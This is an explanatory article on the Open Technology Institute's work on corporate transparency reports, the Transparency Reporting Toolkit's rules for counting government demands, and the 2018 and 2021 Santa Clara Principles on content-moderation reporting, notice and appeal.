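# The Open Technology Institute, transparency reporting and the Santa Clara Principles

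## The Open Technology Institute and the spread of transparency reports

A transparency report is a company's regular public report of figures on government demands, the content it removes, or both. Google published the first one in 2010. The Open Technology Institute (OTI), a technology program at the Washington think tank New America, has since pressed other internet companies to publish such reports and to count the same things in the same way. In 2016, OTI and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society published guides to reporting on government demands for user data, the start of their Transparency Reporting Toolkit. In 2018, OTI helped write the Santa Clara Principles, minimum standards for how platforms report and explain their content removals. A coalition revised and expanded the principles in 2021.

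Content moderation is a platform's enforcement of its own rules, or of the law, on what users post. It often starts with a flag, which is a report by a person, a government or software that some content may break the rules. A person or software then judges the content, and if the platform removes it, that removal is called a takedown. Counts of flags and takedowns measure different things, because a thousand users can flag one video and produce a single takedown or none.

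Both people and software moderate content. OTI explained in New America's *The Promises—and Pitfalls—of Content Regulation in the Digital Age* (2018) that human reviewers can understand context and culture, but cost more than many small companies can afford. Software can handle large volumes of material. PhotoDNA, a program for finding known images of child sexual abuse, turns an image gray, lays a grid over it and gives each square a number. The numbers form a signature, which the program looks for in other images. This works well for pictures that are illegal everywhere. Companies have also used the technique on terrorist material, though people agree much less about what is illegal there.

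### OTI and its funders

New America set up OTI in 2009 as the Open Technology Initiative, under Sascha Meinrath, and the Ford Foundation gave $50,000 for its first four projects. A 2011 event notice, the Berkman Center's *Open Technology Initiative*, describes early work that had little to do with platforms: neighborhood wireless networks in Philadelphia and Detroit, a global system for measuring broadband, and a mesh network that activists could run from their own phones if a regime cut them off. OTI turned to policy in 2014, according to its own history, *Open Technology Institute at 15* (2025). Alan Davidson took over from Meinrath that year. Kevin Bankston, an expert on federal surveillance and free expression, succeeded Davidson, and OTI did most of its work on transparency reports under Bankston.

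OTI still exists, with Lilian Coral listed as its head in the 2025 history, and belongs to New America's group of Technology and Democracy programs. New America's *Events* page lists "Technology & Democracy" as one of five issue areas on the think tank's 2026 website. But OTI's focus has shifted to data privacy, universal internet access, and artificial intelligence that serves the public interest, which were its stated aims for 2025. Its history presents the Santa Clara Principles as a past achievement, and the five lines of work OTI plans next do not include transparency reports. A year-end message from the whole group, Briñas (2025), in *Technology and Democracy 2025 Impact Report*, also focuses on AI, data and broadband.

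Some of OTI's money comes from the companies whose reports it assesses. The funder list in the Open Technology Institute's *Year In Review* (2018), which covers 2017, includes Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, the cable and phone companies Comcast, Charter and T-Mobile, several large foundations and the US State Department. The all-time list in the 2025 history adds Amazon, Twitter, Dropbox and Uber. When the Santa Clara Principles came out in May 2018, Next TV's *Edge Content 'Moderation' Principles Unveiled* named Google, Facebook, Amazon and Comcast as OTI funders. OTI's lists give no amounts, so the companies' share of the budget can't be calculated from them. The Ford Foundation does publish amounts. Its 2015 grant, *Core support for the Open Technology Institute*, gave $900,000 to OTI and another New America initiative.

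People also moved between OTI and the companies. Davidson had founded Google's Washington policy office in 2005, according to the Benton Institute's *New America Announces New Leadership and Program on Technology*. Bankston left in 2019 to become a director of privacy policy at Facebook. New America's (2019) announcement of the move included his description of himself as a "vocal critic" of Facebook's "past mistakes".

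A funder can get a better grade without asking for one, because the grader may set standards the funder already meets or scrutinize others more closely. New America has been suspected of favoring a funder before. In 2017 it parted with Barry Lynn, whose Open Markets program had praised a European antitrust ruling against Google, and the New York Times reported that it did so to please Google. Anne-Marie Slaughter, then New America's chief executive, denied any improper influence, but 25 current and former employees signed a letter raising concerns about sponsors. New America now lists Open Markets on its *Former Programs* page.

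Nothing comparable has come out about OTI's work on transparency reports, and some evidence points against donor influence. Ranking Digital Rights, an independent project that OTI hosted, gave every company in its 2015 index, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, a failing grade for reporting on removals under the company's own rules. Such grades are easy to check, because anyone can open a company's report and see whether the number is there. The choice of which numbers to ask for is harder to audit, so a donor's influence would be hardest to see there.

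### How reporting on government demands spread

Google voluntarily published its first transparency report in 2010, covering government requests for user data and for the removal of content in the United States and abroad. New America's *Case Study #3*, OTI's history of the practice, traces the decision partly to China, which had also pushed Google toward encrypting connections by default and offering two-factor login. The other motive was to change the US law on when police may demand data from online services, a goal Google shared with privacy advocates. Showing how often police use this power makes it easier to argue for limits on it.

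For three years, few companies followed Google in publishing transparency reports. LinkedIn and Microsoft did, as did Twitter, where former Google employees continued the practice. During that period, Ryan Budish of the Berkman Center, who co-wrote the toolkit, asked companies what held them back. He told Harvard Law School in 2016 that many were "not particularly excited". Small firms lacked the staff, and some companies feared that a report would bring them more requests from law enforcement.

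In the summer of 2013, Edward Snowden disclosed how the National Security Agency collected phone records and gained access to internet users' data. Customers wanted to know what the companies had handed over, and a published count was one of the few answers a company could give. Within a year nearly all the major online services were publishing reports, and phone and cable companies had begun to do so too. Companies and advocates also fought together for permission to publish figures on national security demands, and Congress loosened the rules in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. By 2016 more than fifty US internet and telecommunications companies had published reports.

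Each company had decided for itself what to count. Budish and colleagues found that the reports used different definitions, categories and time periods. If a court order names five accounts, a company that counts orders records one request, while a company that counts accounts records five and appears to receive five times as many requests. The reports could still show how one company's figures changed from year to year if it kept the same method, but nobody could add the figures into a national total or use them to rank companies. This was a serious limitation because American police and intelligence agencies did not publish such totals themselves.

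The work had one benefit that surprised the researchers. Many companies told them that to produce a report at all, they had to improve how they handled government requests.

### What OTI's case study can show

The history of these years comes largely from OTI, which wrote it to learn how advocates can get internet companies to protect their users. Its "Do the Right Thing" project produced a timeline and short narrative for each of three practices that had become standard (default encryption of data in transit, two-factor login and transparency reports). New America's *Getting Internet Companies To Do The Right Thing* describes four stages: no company does it, one company does, a few do and it counts as best practice, and almost all the major ones do. For transparency reports, the first stage ended in 2010 and the last began in the year after the Snowden leaks.

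OTI calls the Snowden disclosures the most powerful cause of the spread, and the timing supports this. The number of companies reporting regularly grew about tenfold after mid-2013, and whole industries that had shown no interest before joined in. It is hard to think of another event that would explain both. OTI also describes a domino effect, in which each new report put pressure on the publisher's competitors. Consistent with this, some companies told Budish that they published to outdo rivals.

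The credit OTI gives to advocates is less well supported. OTI writes that their influence "cannot be overestimated", and singles out "Who Has Your Back?", a scorecard from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Since 2011 the scorecard had rated companies on, among other things, whether they published a transparency report. But in the two years before the Snowden disclosures, only a handful of companies published one. OTI also mentions the Ranking Digital Rights index, but this first came out in 2015, after the surge, so it could at most have kept up the pressure on latecomers and foreign companies.

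The choice of cases is also a problem, because all three practices succeeded. Learning which pressures work would require comparing them with a practice that advocates pushed for and companies resisted. OTI's narrative includes one, reporting on takedowns under a company's own rules, but does not use it as a comparison. Many of the same companies faced calls for those figures in the same years. They received failing grades from Ranking Digital Rights in 2015 and did only slightly better in 2017, but no scandal had made it damaging for them to stay silent. This comparison suggests that scorecards influence companies that already have their own reason to publish, and do much less by themselves. One comparison cannot settle the matter, but this explanation fits the dates better than OTI's more generous account. The *Year In Review* calls the case studies a "roadmap" for advocates, and an author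 with that aim will naturally look for methods advocates can use, which excludes scandals like the Snowden leaks that they cannot arrange.

### The missing figures on companies' own removals

By 2016 most internet companies with transparency reports gave some figures on copyright takedowns, and a growing number covered government demands to remove content. In both cases, someone outside the company requests the removal under a law. Platforms also remove posts that break their own terms of service, but they published almost nothing about these removals. The online marketplace Etsy was the first to give any figures on them, in July 2015. Twitter added some in February 2016. Google later released partial data for YouTube, and Microsoft did so for "revenge porn" (sexual images published without the subject's consent).

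Companies were silent about their own takedowns partly because transparency reports had spread as a response to government surveillance, which let companies side with their users against the state. Publishing a count of its own takedowns puts a company in the position of the censor, which is much less attractive. Outsiders also did not know what to ask for. A working group of the Freedom Online Coalition, an intergovernmental body, had called for openness about these removals, as had David Kaye, the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression, but neither listed the numbers companies should publish. They could hardly have done so while companies kept their procedures secret and the public learned of them mostly through leaked documents.

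Bankston and Liz Woolery, a senior policy analyst at OTI, tried to supply that list in *We Need To Shine A Light On Private Online Censorship*, an essay published on the technology blog Techdirt on January 31, 2018. Two days later, platform companies were due to meet at Santa Clara University to discuss how they moderate content. The essay begins with the conflicting criticisms of the platforms. Governments and many users wanted more content removed, and faster, while others complained of political bias or of rules so broad that they caught harmless speech. Nobody outside the companies had the figures to judge who was right. Bankston and Woolery argued that the question of whether platforms should have the power to moderate content has no good answer until the public can see how they use it.

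Bankston and Woolery wanted companies to start by reporting how much content and how many accounts they removed, and how often they interfered with posts and accounts in other ways. They also wanted companies to report content that governments had flagged. Their example was the Counter Terrorism Internet Referral Unit, a British police unit to which YouTube had given "super flagger" status, which let it flag videos in bulk. If a platform removes a video that a government flagged because the video breaks the platform's own rules, the removal may not appear in a count of legal demands, even though the government prompted it. They also asked for figures by category, such as harassment or extremist speech, or by the specific rule each post had broken, along with plain explanations and examples.

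The essay argues that companies would benefit too. A platform criticized for doing too little could show how much it was doing and how hard the job was, and openness might win back some of the trust that users had lost. The essay also expects the figures to make companies more accountable. Earlier reports on data requests had exposed countries that made outsized demands, so reports on takedowns would likewise expose sudden spikes, and few companies would want to be seen as the harshest censor or the most lax.

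The last step of that argument is weak. A government's demand for data comes from outside the company, so the public can learn something about that government from a high count. A high count of takedowns could result from strict rules, a flood of spam, a large user base or many mistakes, and the total does not show which. The essay's list has no figure for error, such as the share of removals that a platform reverses when users appeal. Takedowns also measure only what a platform caught, and Bankston and Woolery said policymakers needed to know how much harmful material was on it. And a company that merely wants to avoid having the highest or lowest count has a reason to move toward the average, whether or not its individual decisions are right. Publishing totals is still worthwhile, because nobody can begin to ask about errors without them, but critics could not learn who was right from the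 listed figures alone.

The first large releases came within three months. In the same week of April 2018, YouTube published detailed removal figures and Facebook published its internal moderation guidelines. In a follow-up article on Techdirt, *Facebook And Google Finally Take First Steps*, Bankston hoped that other companies would follow, as they had after the Snowden disclosures, and perhaps faster. The article also warned that without a common format, the new reports would become the same "crazy quilt" as the old ones.

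## How the Transparency Reporting Toolkit tells companies to count

OTI and the Berkman Klein Center had already tried to standardize the older kind of report, on government demands for user data. In *The Transparency Reporting Toolkit* (Woolery, Budish and Bankston, 2016), they first compared the reports that 43 US internet and telecommunications companies had published before July 10, 2015. They left out requests from foreign governments because legal procedures and definitions vary so much between countries.

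The survey came out in March 2016 as eight memos. Four cover how companies sort the requests they receive, how they define legal terms, how they count the people affected, and what legal documents they require before releasing each kind of data. The other four cover how companies distinguish the content of a message from other data about it, how often they comply, whether they tell the user, and what they publish about national security orders. Seven memos name companies as models for others. The one on national security does not, because Congress had just changed the rules.

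Woolery and colleagues saw the clearest need for improvement in how companies categorized legal demands. Eight companies, including Google, Facebook, AT&T and Verizon, gave a separate figure for each type of demand. Amazon, Twitter and Tumblr separated some types and grouped the rest under headings such as "court orders". Apple, Microsoft and Yahoo combined nearly all demands into one figure. Many reports also didn't explain their terms. Of the 43 companies, 18 defined a search warrant and only seven defined a wiretap order.

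AT&T's report for the second half of 2014 shows how much a total depends on the unit counted. Police made 692 demands for lists of the phones that had connected to particular cell towers. One demand can cover several towers, so AT&T carried out 1,839 searches. It did not track how many phone numbers it handed over, the figure that would matter most to its customers.

In December 2016, Woolery and colleagues turned their findings into a guide and a template, with blank tables and stock paragraphs for companies to fill in. They took most of their recommendations from existing reports. This made the advice easier to follow, since at least one company had usually done it already, but it also kept the standard close to what companies were already willing to publish. For example, the guide lists naming the agency behind each request only as an optional extra, because few companies did it. The March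 plan had also included an online portal to gather all companies' standardized figures, but by December Woolery and colleagues listed only the survey and the guide as parts of the toolkit.

### From a request to a published figure

Woolery and colleagues recommend that companies track each request in a single central log, from its arrival until they reply. Some companies had tracked requests in a shared email inbox, and others had let each local office handle its own.

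Staff then have to work out what kind of request it is. They can't rely on the title, because companies told the researchers that some requests carried the wrong label, whether by mistake or on purpose. The type matters because it affects what a company can or must hand over. US law separates content, which is like the letter inside an envelope, from non-content, which is like the names and addresses on the outside. Many companies release content only under a warrant. The main types are:

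| Type of demand | Who approves it, and on what grounds | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause to suspect a crime | Stored content, such as emails and photos |
| Subpoena | A prosecutor or agency, usually without a judge, if the material is relevant to an investigation | Basic subscriber details and call records |
| D order, after section 2703(d) of the federal criminal code | A judge, on specific facts that suggest the data matters to a criminal investigation | Other stored records, such as the sender, recipient and date of an email |
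| Wiretap order | A judge, on probable cause, if other methods have failed, probably would fail or are too dangerous | The content of communications as they happen, for 30 days |
| Pen register or trap and trace order | A court, once the agency certifies that the data is likely to be relevant | Live non-content data, such as the numbers a person calls, typically for 60 days |
| Emergency request | No court; the company decides whether to help | Whatever the company believes would help prevent death or serious injury |

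The Transparency Reporting Toolkit tells companies to publish the number of requests of each type every six months. A shorter period would leave too little time to prepare the report, and a longer one would make the data stale and trends harder to spot. A company that received no wiretap orders should print a zero, because readers could take a missing column for a refusal to report. Subpoenas get two columns, one for criminal and one for civil investigations, and only those from government bodies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, count. Subpoenas from private lawsuits are left out of the table, although the toolkit urges companies to consider tracking them too. Requests to preserve data go in a separate table, because the company hands nothing over.

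Next, the company reports outcomes for each type of demand: how many requests it rejected in full, how many turned up no data, how many led it to disclose content, and how many led it to disclose only non-content data. Most companies that published outcomes in 2016 gave one set of totals for all demands. Separate figures can expose misuse. For instance, pen register orders do not cover content, so a report of content disclosed under one would be a sign that something had gone wrong.

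Finally, the toolkit tells companies to count notice to users in three groups: requests that came with a gag order, requests without one where the company told the user before disclosing data, and requests without one where it did not. The third group is the most revealing because no gag order stopped the company from telling the user. Readers still need to know how a company defines a case without notice. Twitter, for example, included requests it had never answered.

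Woolery and colleagues recommend above all that companies explain exactly what they are counting. They thought this alone would make transparency reports far more valuable, even if companies ignored the rest of the guide.

### Rules for the hard cases

A count of requests does not show how many people they reach, so many companies also published a figure for "accounts affected". The researchers could not tell how the companies had calculated it. The Transparency Reporting Toolkit recommends counting selectors, which are identifiers, such as email addresses or phone numbers, that a request tells a company to search for. Staff can count the selectors listed in a request without searching any records. A selector count still does not show how many people are affected, because five email aliases may belong to one account, and one IP address, which identifies an internet connection, may lead to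 many accounts.

Companies that also want to show how many accounts were at stake can use a formula that the researchers learned of in their interviews:

accounts potentially affected = accounts affected where the company disclosed data + selectors in the requests it did not answer

Suppose a company receives ten requests that name 25 selectors in all. It answers eight requests, disclosing data from 30 accounts, and refuses the other two, which name five selectors. The number of accounts potentially affected is 30 + 5 = 35, and the average request names 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5 selectors.

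The total of 35 adds 30 accounts to five selectors, which are different units. The eight answered requests named 20 selectors and reached 30 accounts, or 1.5 accounts per selector. At that rate, the refused requests, which named five selectors, would have reached seven or eight accounts. If all five selectors were aliases of one person, they would have reached only one. The company can't find out the actual number without running the search, so the formula gives a rough figure that takes no extra work to produce.

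The toolkit tells companies to count each renewal of an order as a new order. A wiretap order runs for 30 days, so a 90-day wiretap takes one order and two renewals, and the company reports three orders and counts the target's account three times. No company had explained in its report how it handled renewals, so Woolery and colleagues based the rule on conversations with companies and experts. They learned that most companies already counted the accounts again. The resulting total fairly measures how often courts approved surveillance, but it exaggerates the number of people under surveillance.

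Amended requests also count as new ones. If a company sends back a request because it is too broad or has the wrong form, it records a rejection. If the police return with a corrected version, it records another request. The company can finish its report without waiting to see whether the police will try again, and readers learn how many requests were faulty at first. But the rule makes companies look as if they refuse more than they do. If the police correct the two refused requests in the example and the company complies, its report will show twelve requests and two rejections, a refusal rate of 17 percent, although the police eventually got an answer to all ten original requests. The formula would also count some accounts twice, first as selectors in the refused version and then as accounts in the corrected one.

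Police often combine two types of demand in one document. For example, they have used a D order together with a pen register order to track a phone's location in real time, which a pen register order alone cannot legally authorize. Woolery and colleagues recommend counting a combined order once, under its most invasive part. Live surveillance is traditionally considered more invasive than access to stored records, so this order would count as a pen register order. Counting each part separately would make a single demand for a phone's location appear as two, and staff would have to find out how the police were using the order before they could count it. The recommended method undercounts because it leaves the D order out of the table. Woolery and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the choice as unresolved.

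The Transparency Reporting Toolkit tells companies to give exact figures wherever the law allows, instead of ranges such as "fewer than ten", and to include percentages only as a supplement. A compliance rate of 80 percent could mean four requests out of five or 40,000 out of 50,000, and readers can't add up percentages from different companies to get a total.

The Transparency Reporting Toolkit suggests that companies sort requests from abroad into two groups, requests for data they already hold and requests for data they will collect in the future, because an employee without legal training can tell these apart. It does not match each country's legal terms with American ones. No company was using this method at the time.

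### Bands for national security demands

US law did not allow exact figures for national security demands. National security letters are secret FBI subpoenas for non-content data in terrorism and espionage investigations. FISA orders, which take their name from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, come from a special court and can cover content as well. Both usually bar the company from revealing them. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 let companies publish a band, which is a range such as 0-499, in place of the exact number. It offered four options, and in June 2016 Woolery and colleagues checked which ones 41 companies had chosen:

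| Width of band | What the company could report | Timing | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Separate bands for letters, FISA orders for content and FISA orders for non-content, and for the selectors in each; a further split of non-content selectors by legal authority | Every six months, with FISA figures delayed by at least 180 days | 4 |
| 500 | The same, without the further split | The same | 8 |
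| 250 | One band for all demands together and one for all selectors | Every six months, with no delay | 11 |
| 100 | The same as for 250 | Once a year, delayed by at least a year | 0 |

Another 14 companies reported that they had received no such demands, and four did not report on the subject.

The narrower bands give a more precise total but don't show how many demands of each kind a company received. Suppose a company receives 200 national security demands in six months. With bands of 250, it reports 0-249, so readers know the total is below 250. With bands of 500, it reports 0-499 for each of the three kinds of demand, so the total could be as high as 1,497. Reporting each kind separately becomes useful only when a company receives at least 500 demands of one kind.

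The companies' choices mostly followed this logic. Facebook, Google and Microsoft used bands of 500, while Dropbox and LinkedIn, which received fewer demands, used 250. Woolery and colleagues would have preferred 500 for everyone except the large telecommunications companies, so that readers could combine and compare the figures. They wanted those companies to use bands of 1,000 and publish everything that option allowed. Comcast and Sprint chose bands of 1,000 but left out the separate FISA figures. Congress had allowed companies to publish those figures partly so that the public could check whether the government was using a new power over call records to collect them in bulk.

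The lowest band always starts at zero, so a company with one letter and a company with 499 publish the same range. But the restrictions apply only to companies that have received a secret demand, and the others can report zero, so a company that publishes 0-499 has probably received one. At least one company changed the start of its range from zero to one after it got permission to publish a demand.

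### The 2018 toolkit on takedowns

The Open Technology Institute (OTI) extended the toolkit to content takedowns in October 2018. *Announcing OTI's New Transparency Reporting Toolkit Focused on Content Takedowns* describes a survey of how internet platforms and telecommunications companies report the content they remove. The toolkit covers content that companies remove or block for legal reasons or under their own policies. As in 2016, OTI drew best practices from the survey.

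Takedowns are harder to standardize than data requests. US companies can all report search warrants in the same column because the law defines what a search warrant is. But each platform writes its own rules on speech, so one may classify a post as harassment while another classifies it as abuse or allows it.

A month later, the Open Technology Institute's *Pressing Facebook for More Transparency and Accountability Around Content Moderation* (2018) made five requests based on the new toolkit and the Santa Clara Principles, which have their own list of numbers to report. Facebook had published separate figures for categories such as hate speech and spam. OTI asked for one total across all of Facebook's rules, and for the number of users who had lost posts or accounts. It also asked how much content automated tools had found or removed in each category, because Facebook had given such figures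 only for terrorist material.

The other two requests concerned flags. Facebook did not publish how many items users had flagged, so outsiders could not work out what share of them broke the rules. OTI also repeated its call for figures on government flags, and asked for the same on flags from "trusted flaggers", who have a direct channel to the company. With figures for both users and governments, outsiders could check which of the two flagged content more accurately. Automattic, the company behind WordPress, already reported how many referrals it received from government units.

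The choice of unit also caused problems when companies reported how they enforced their own rules. Facebook and YouTube counted pieces of content, while Twitter counted accounts in its first enforcement figures, published in December 2018. The Open Technology Institute's *Twitter's Latest Transparency Report Sheds New Light on Content Moderation* (2018) praises Twitter for explaining how it avoided counting the same account twice, but asks all three companies to publish both numbers. A count of removed posts doesn't show how many people were affected, because 1,000 removed posts could come from 1,000 people or from one.

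Twitter's report also shows how hard such figures are to interpret. Users had reported 2,814,940 accounts for abuse, and Twitter acted against 248,629 of them, or about 9 percent. OTI interpreted this to mean that users report far too much or choose the wrong rule. But the figures would be the same if Twitter had left a great deal of real abuse online. Someone would have to review a sample of the reported tweets to tell these explanations apart.

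### Reporting on government demands in 2026

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital rights group, reports that 88 technology companies had issued transparency reports on free expression and privacy by July 2021. *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice about government restrictions* (Ross, 2026) finds that the level of detail on government demands still varies widely. Ross works for the Global Network Initiative, which assesses its member companies on free expression and privacy. The article draws on a meeting of members and outside experts, so it is better evidence of what companies and advocates worry about than of how many companies follow the toolkit.

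Many of the advocates' recommendations remain unmet. Advocates still want companies to name the authority behind each request, which the 2016 guide left optional, so that requests from bodies with very different legal powers aren't counted together. They also want companies to explain more fully why they complied. Telecommunications companies have fallen further behind internet platforms. In its latest assessment of 12 telecommunications companies, Ranking Digital Rights found that their openness about government demands had declined over time. It suspects that state ownership and the terms of national licenses are part of the cause. But many of those that do report regularly now explain their procedures more clearly.

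Most reports still leave out posts that platforms remove under their own rules after a government flag. Companies at the meeting said that they would have to rebuild their data systems to record these cases, and that posts flagged by several kinds of people are hard to classify. Gag orders are also common. In some countries the authorities have direct access to a company's data streams, so they never send a request and the company has nothing to log or report to the user.

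Several laws now require transparency reports, including ones in India, Japan and the UK and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which makes reporting, notice and appeal compulsory for many online services. Such laws less often require figures on government demands. At some companies, especially small ones, the compulsory reports seem to have weakened support for voluntary ones, because the same staff have to satisfy different rules in each country. At other companies, they have strengthened the habit of openness.

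Advocates use the voluntary reports, but few contact the companies after publication, so companies also wonder who reads the reports. Paradigm Initiative draws on them for its yearly review of digital rights in Africa, and Bolo Bhi, a Pakistani group, cites them in lawsuits over the misuse of government powers. The figures can also change a company's own behavior. One company at the meeting had made major changes to how it collects and keeps user data, partly because government demands were growing broader. Governments still rarely publish such data, although the US judiciary has decided to disclose, starting in 2029, when courts authorize wiretaps that use spyware.

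OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to publish reports on government demands. AI companies could face demands that the 2016 categories do not cover, such as an order to change a model's training data or safeguards. Ross found no sign that current reports have a category for such demands.

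## What the Santa Clara Principles ask of platforms, in 2018 and 2021

The Santa Clara Principles cover a platform's own decisions about what users post. Like the toolkit, they call on platforms to publish figures, but they also set out what a platform should do for each user whose post it removes.

### How eight authors wrote the 2018 Principles

Eric Goldman, a law professor, organized the conference of platform companies at Santa Clara University on February 2, 2018, and introduced it in *It's Time to Talk About Internet Companies' Content Moderation Operations* (2018). He also supported a small private workshop alongside it, where advocates and academics discussed what to ask of the platforms. The workshop participants released three principles on May 7, at a second conference in Washington, and called them a starting point.

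*Santa Clara Principles 1.0* (Raicu, Suzor and colleagues, 2018) lists four organizations and four academics as authors. The organizations are OTI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) Foundation of Northern California. The academics are Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University, Nicolas Suzor of Queensland University of Technology, Sarah T. Roberts of UCLA, and Sarah Myers West of the University of Southern California.

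OTI's contribution is hard to establish because the eight authors signed the text jointly. The best clue is an essay Bankston and Woolery published on Techdirt just before the workshop. The 2018 Principles include the main figures they requested, but they did not ask platforms to notify users or hear appeals. EFF had more experience with those issues, having collected users' reports of takedowns since 2015 through its Onlinecensorship.org project. So OTI probably contributed most to the part on numbers, although other authors may have come to the workshop with similar lists.

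### Numbers, notice and appeal

Under the principle on numbers, a platform should publish how many posts and accounts were flagged, and how many posts it removed and accounts it suspended. It should break down both sets of figures by the rule broken, by format (such as text, image or live stream), by the source of the flag (such as governments, trusted flaggers, users or software), and by the location of the flaggers and affected users, where this is apparent. The report should ideally come out every quarter, twice as often as the 2016 guide recommends for government demands. The data should be openly licensed and machine-readable.

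Notice is what a platform tells a user whose content or account it has acted against. The platform must at least identify the content with a link, excerpt or other detail, and explain which specific clause of the rules the content broke, how the platform detected it, and how to appeal. Individual flaggers should generally stay anonymous, but the platform must say if a government flagged the content, unless the law forbids this. Users must still be able to read the notice after losing their account, so a message in the account's own inbox isn't enough. People who flag content should get a log of their reports and the outcomes.

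Raicu and colleagues also ask platforms to explain their rules to everyone in advance by giving examples of what is and isn't allowed, publishing the guidelines reviewers use, and describing how software detects each category of content.

Under the Santa Clara Principles, users should be able to appeal any removal or suspension. A person or panel that took no part in the first decision must review the case, consider any new information from the user, and explain the result well enough for the user to understand it. The appeal must be "timely", but the text sets no deadline. The Principles add that review by an independent outside body may become important in the long term.

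### One removed video

Suppose Leila, a user in Beirut, posts a video of a street after an airstrike. Software flags it as terrorist propaganda, and the platform removes it. Under the 2018 Principles, the platform counts the video in ten published figures: the total numbers of posts flagged and removed, and the same two counts for the terrorism rule, for videos, for software flags and for Lebanon. The platform must also send Leila a notice in which it identifies the video, cites the terrorism rule, states that software detected the video and explains how to appeal.

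Leila appeals and adds that the video documents damage to civilian homes. A reviewer who had no part in the removal agrees and restores the video, and the platform tells Leila the result and the reasons. But the platform doesn't have to change any of its published figures, because the 2018 list includes neither appeals nor restored posts. The list also has no rule on whether the platform should subtract Leila's video from its count of removals.

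This gap matters because reversals are some of the best evidence of error. Two platforms could each remove 1,000 videos and publish identical reports, even if one restored 10 on appeal and the other restored 400. Bankston and Woolery's essay had the same gap, which suggests that OTI may have shaped this part of the text.

### Why the authors revised the text

In *Santa Clara Principles update & consultation*, an email inviting comments by June 30, 2020, Suzor admitted that a small group had drafted the 2018 text quickly and "left a lot of important voices out". Most of the authors were based in the United States. Allies elsewhere pointed out that platforms invested more in openness and fair procedures for some countries than for others.

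Moderation had changed too. The history page on the Santa Clara Principles website describes the growing use of downranking, in which software shows a post to fewer people without removing it. It also mentions harmful advertisements, and the public knew little about how these were moderated. During the pandemic, many platforms relied more on software for moderation, and some said they would suspend appeals.

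The Santa Clara Principles' *Call for Submissions* (2020) put 15 questions to the public in March of that year. The organizers had planned to meet people at conferences, but the pandemic forced them to rely on written comments and online sessions. They received nearly thirty detailed submissions from about eighteen countries, according to the Santa Clara Principles consultation report.

One came from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), which held two public workshops to prepare it. The institute asked for the number of appeals and reversed decisions, and the coalition adopted both. It also worried that where most users are prejudiced against a minority, they will flag the minority's posts as offensive. To expose this, it wanted platforms to report how many flagged posts broke no rule. The coalition only encouraged platforms to report flags by source and by the rule allegedly broken,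 which would not show how many flags were unfounded.

The institute also wanted to know how long platforms took to remove flagged content. The coalition left out all such figures because governments had begun to propose penalties for slow removals, and a platform in a hurry is likely to remove too much. That is a good reason not to publish removal times, but the coalition also left out how long platforms take to restore wrongly removed posts, a figure other contributors had proposed. Restoring posts quickly protects free expression. Leila's video, for example, may have lost most of its news value after a month.

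The Montreal AI Ethics Institute used the case of Philando Castile, whom a police officer shot in 2016, to discuss downranking. Castile's girlfriend streamed a video on Facebook, which took it down and later restored it. If Facebook had downranked the video instead, far fewer people might have seen it, and users don't normally learn when a post is downranked. The institute wanted separate principles for measures milder than removal, but the coalition covered both in the same text.

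Some contributors wanted stricter limits on moderation software. The Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of civil society groups, asked in *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation* (2020) for a person to review every removal. The coalition asked only that platforms have high confidence in their software and have a person review appeals. Other contributors wanted figures on the race or occupation of users whose posts platforms removed, to reveal discrimination. The coalition refused because platforms would have had to collect more personal data.

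Thirteen organizations signed the new version, released on December 8, 2021. New America's *The Santa Clara Principles 2.0* (2021) lists the four original organizations and nine others: Access Now, ARTICLE 19, the Brennan Center for Justice, Global Partners Digital, InternetLab, the National Coalition Against Censorship, Ranking Digital Rights, Red en Defensa de los Derechos Digitales and WITNESS. The website now lists a fourteenth, the ACLU Foundation of Southern California. The four academics are no longer authors but are thanked in the text. Facebook and GitHub, a site for sharing software code, also submitted comments.

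### What the 2021 Principles added

The 2021 Santa Clara Principles have three parts. Five foundational principles apply to every company that moderates content:

- Companies should respect human rights and due process at every stage.
- They should publish clear rules in one place.
- Moderators should understand the language and culture of the posts they judge.
- Users should know when a government was involved.
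- Moderation systems should work reliably, and users should be able to understand how they reach decisions.

The second part expands the 2018 demands for numbers, notice and appeal into operational principles for the largest or most mature companies. The third part addresses governments.

The new text covers any "action" against content or accounts, including downranking. It does not cover recommendations or autocomplete, because the coalition decided that these happen too often and in too many contexts for its rules to work. For Leila's video, the figures change as follows:

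| Event | 2018 Principles | 2021 Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the video | One more flagged post, in the total and all four breakdowns | Counting flags is optional |
| The platform removes it | One more removed post, in the total and all four breakdowns | One more action against content, by rule and, if available, country |
| Leila appeals | No figure | One more appeal |
| A reviewer restores it | No figure | One more successful appeal, also counted among appeals over content that software flagged |
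| The platform finds the error itself and restores the video without an appeal | No figure | One more post restored on the platform's own initiative |

The new figures distinguish the two platforms that each removed 1,000 videos. Suppose the first receives 20 appeals and grants 10, while the second receives 800 and grants 400. Both grant 50 percent of appeals, but the first has reversed 1 percent of its removals and the second 40 percent. The text lets platforms publish the percentage of appeals that succeed instead of the number, and readers can calculate the number because platforms must also publish total appeals. But for content that software flagged, a platform may give only the percentage, without saying how many of those appeals it received. None of these figures include removals that users never appealed, so the reversals still leave out many errors.

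The 2021 text also drops a useful count from the 2018 list, the number of removals that began with each kind of flag, including software flags. It includes such a count only for requests from governments. Facebook had argued in the consultation that such counts can mislead, because software may flag a post that a person then decides to remove. But the 2018 breakdown avoided this problem, since it recorded who or what flagged the post, not who decided to remove it.

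Leila's notice must now be in the language of the post or of her settings, and include any deadline for appealing and details of where to get help. Where appropriate, the platform should also leave a notice at the video's old address, so that other people know it was removed. Techdirt's *Implementing Transparency About Content Moderation* (2018) had called this a "tombstone". The reviewer of an appeal must know the language and cultural context, and Leila must be able to track her appeal. Platforms should also consider faster appeals for urgent content, such as political posts during an election. They may make exceptions to notice, such as for spam, if their rules set these out.

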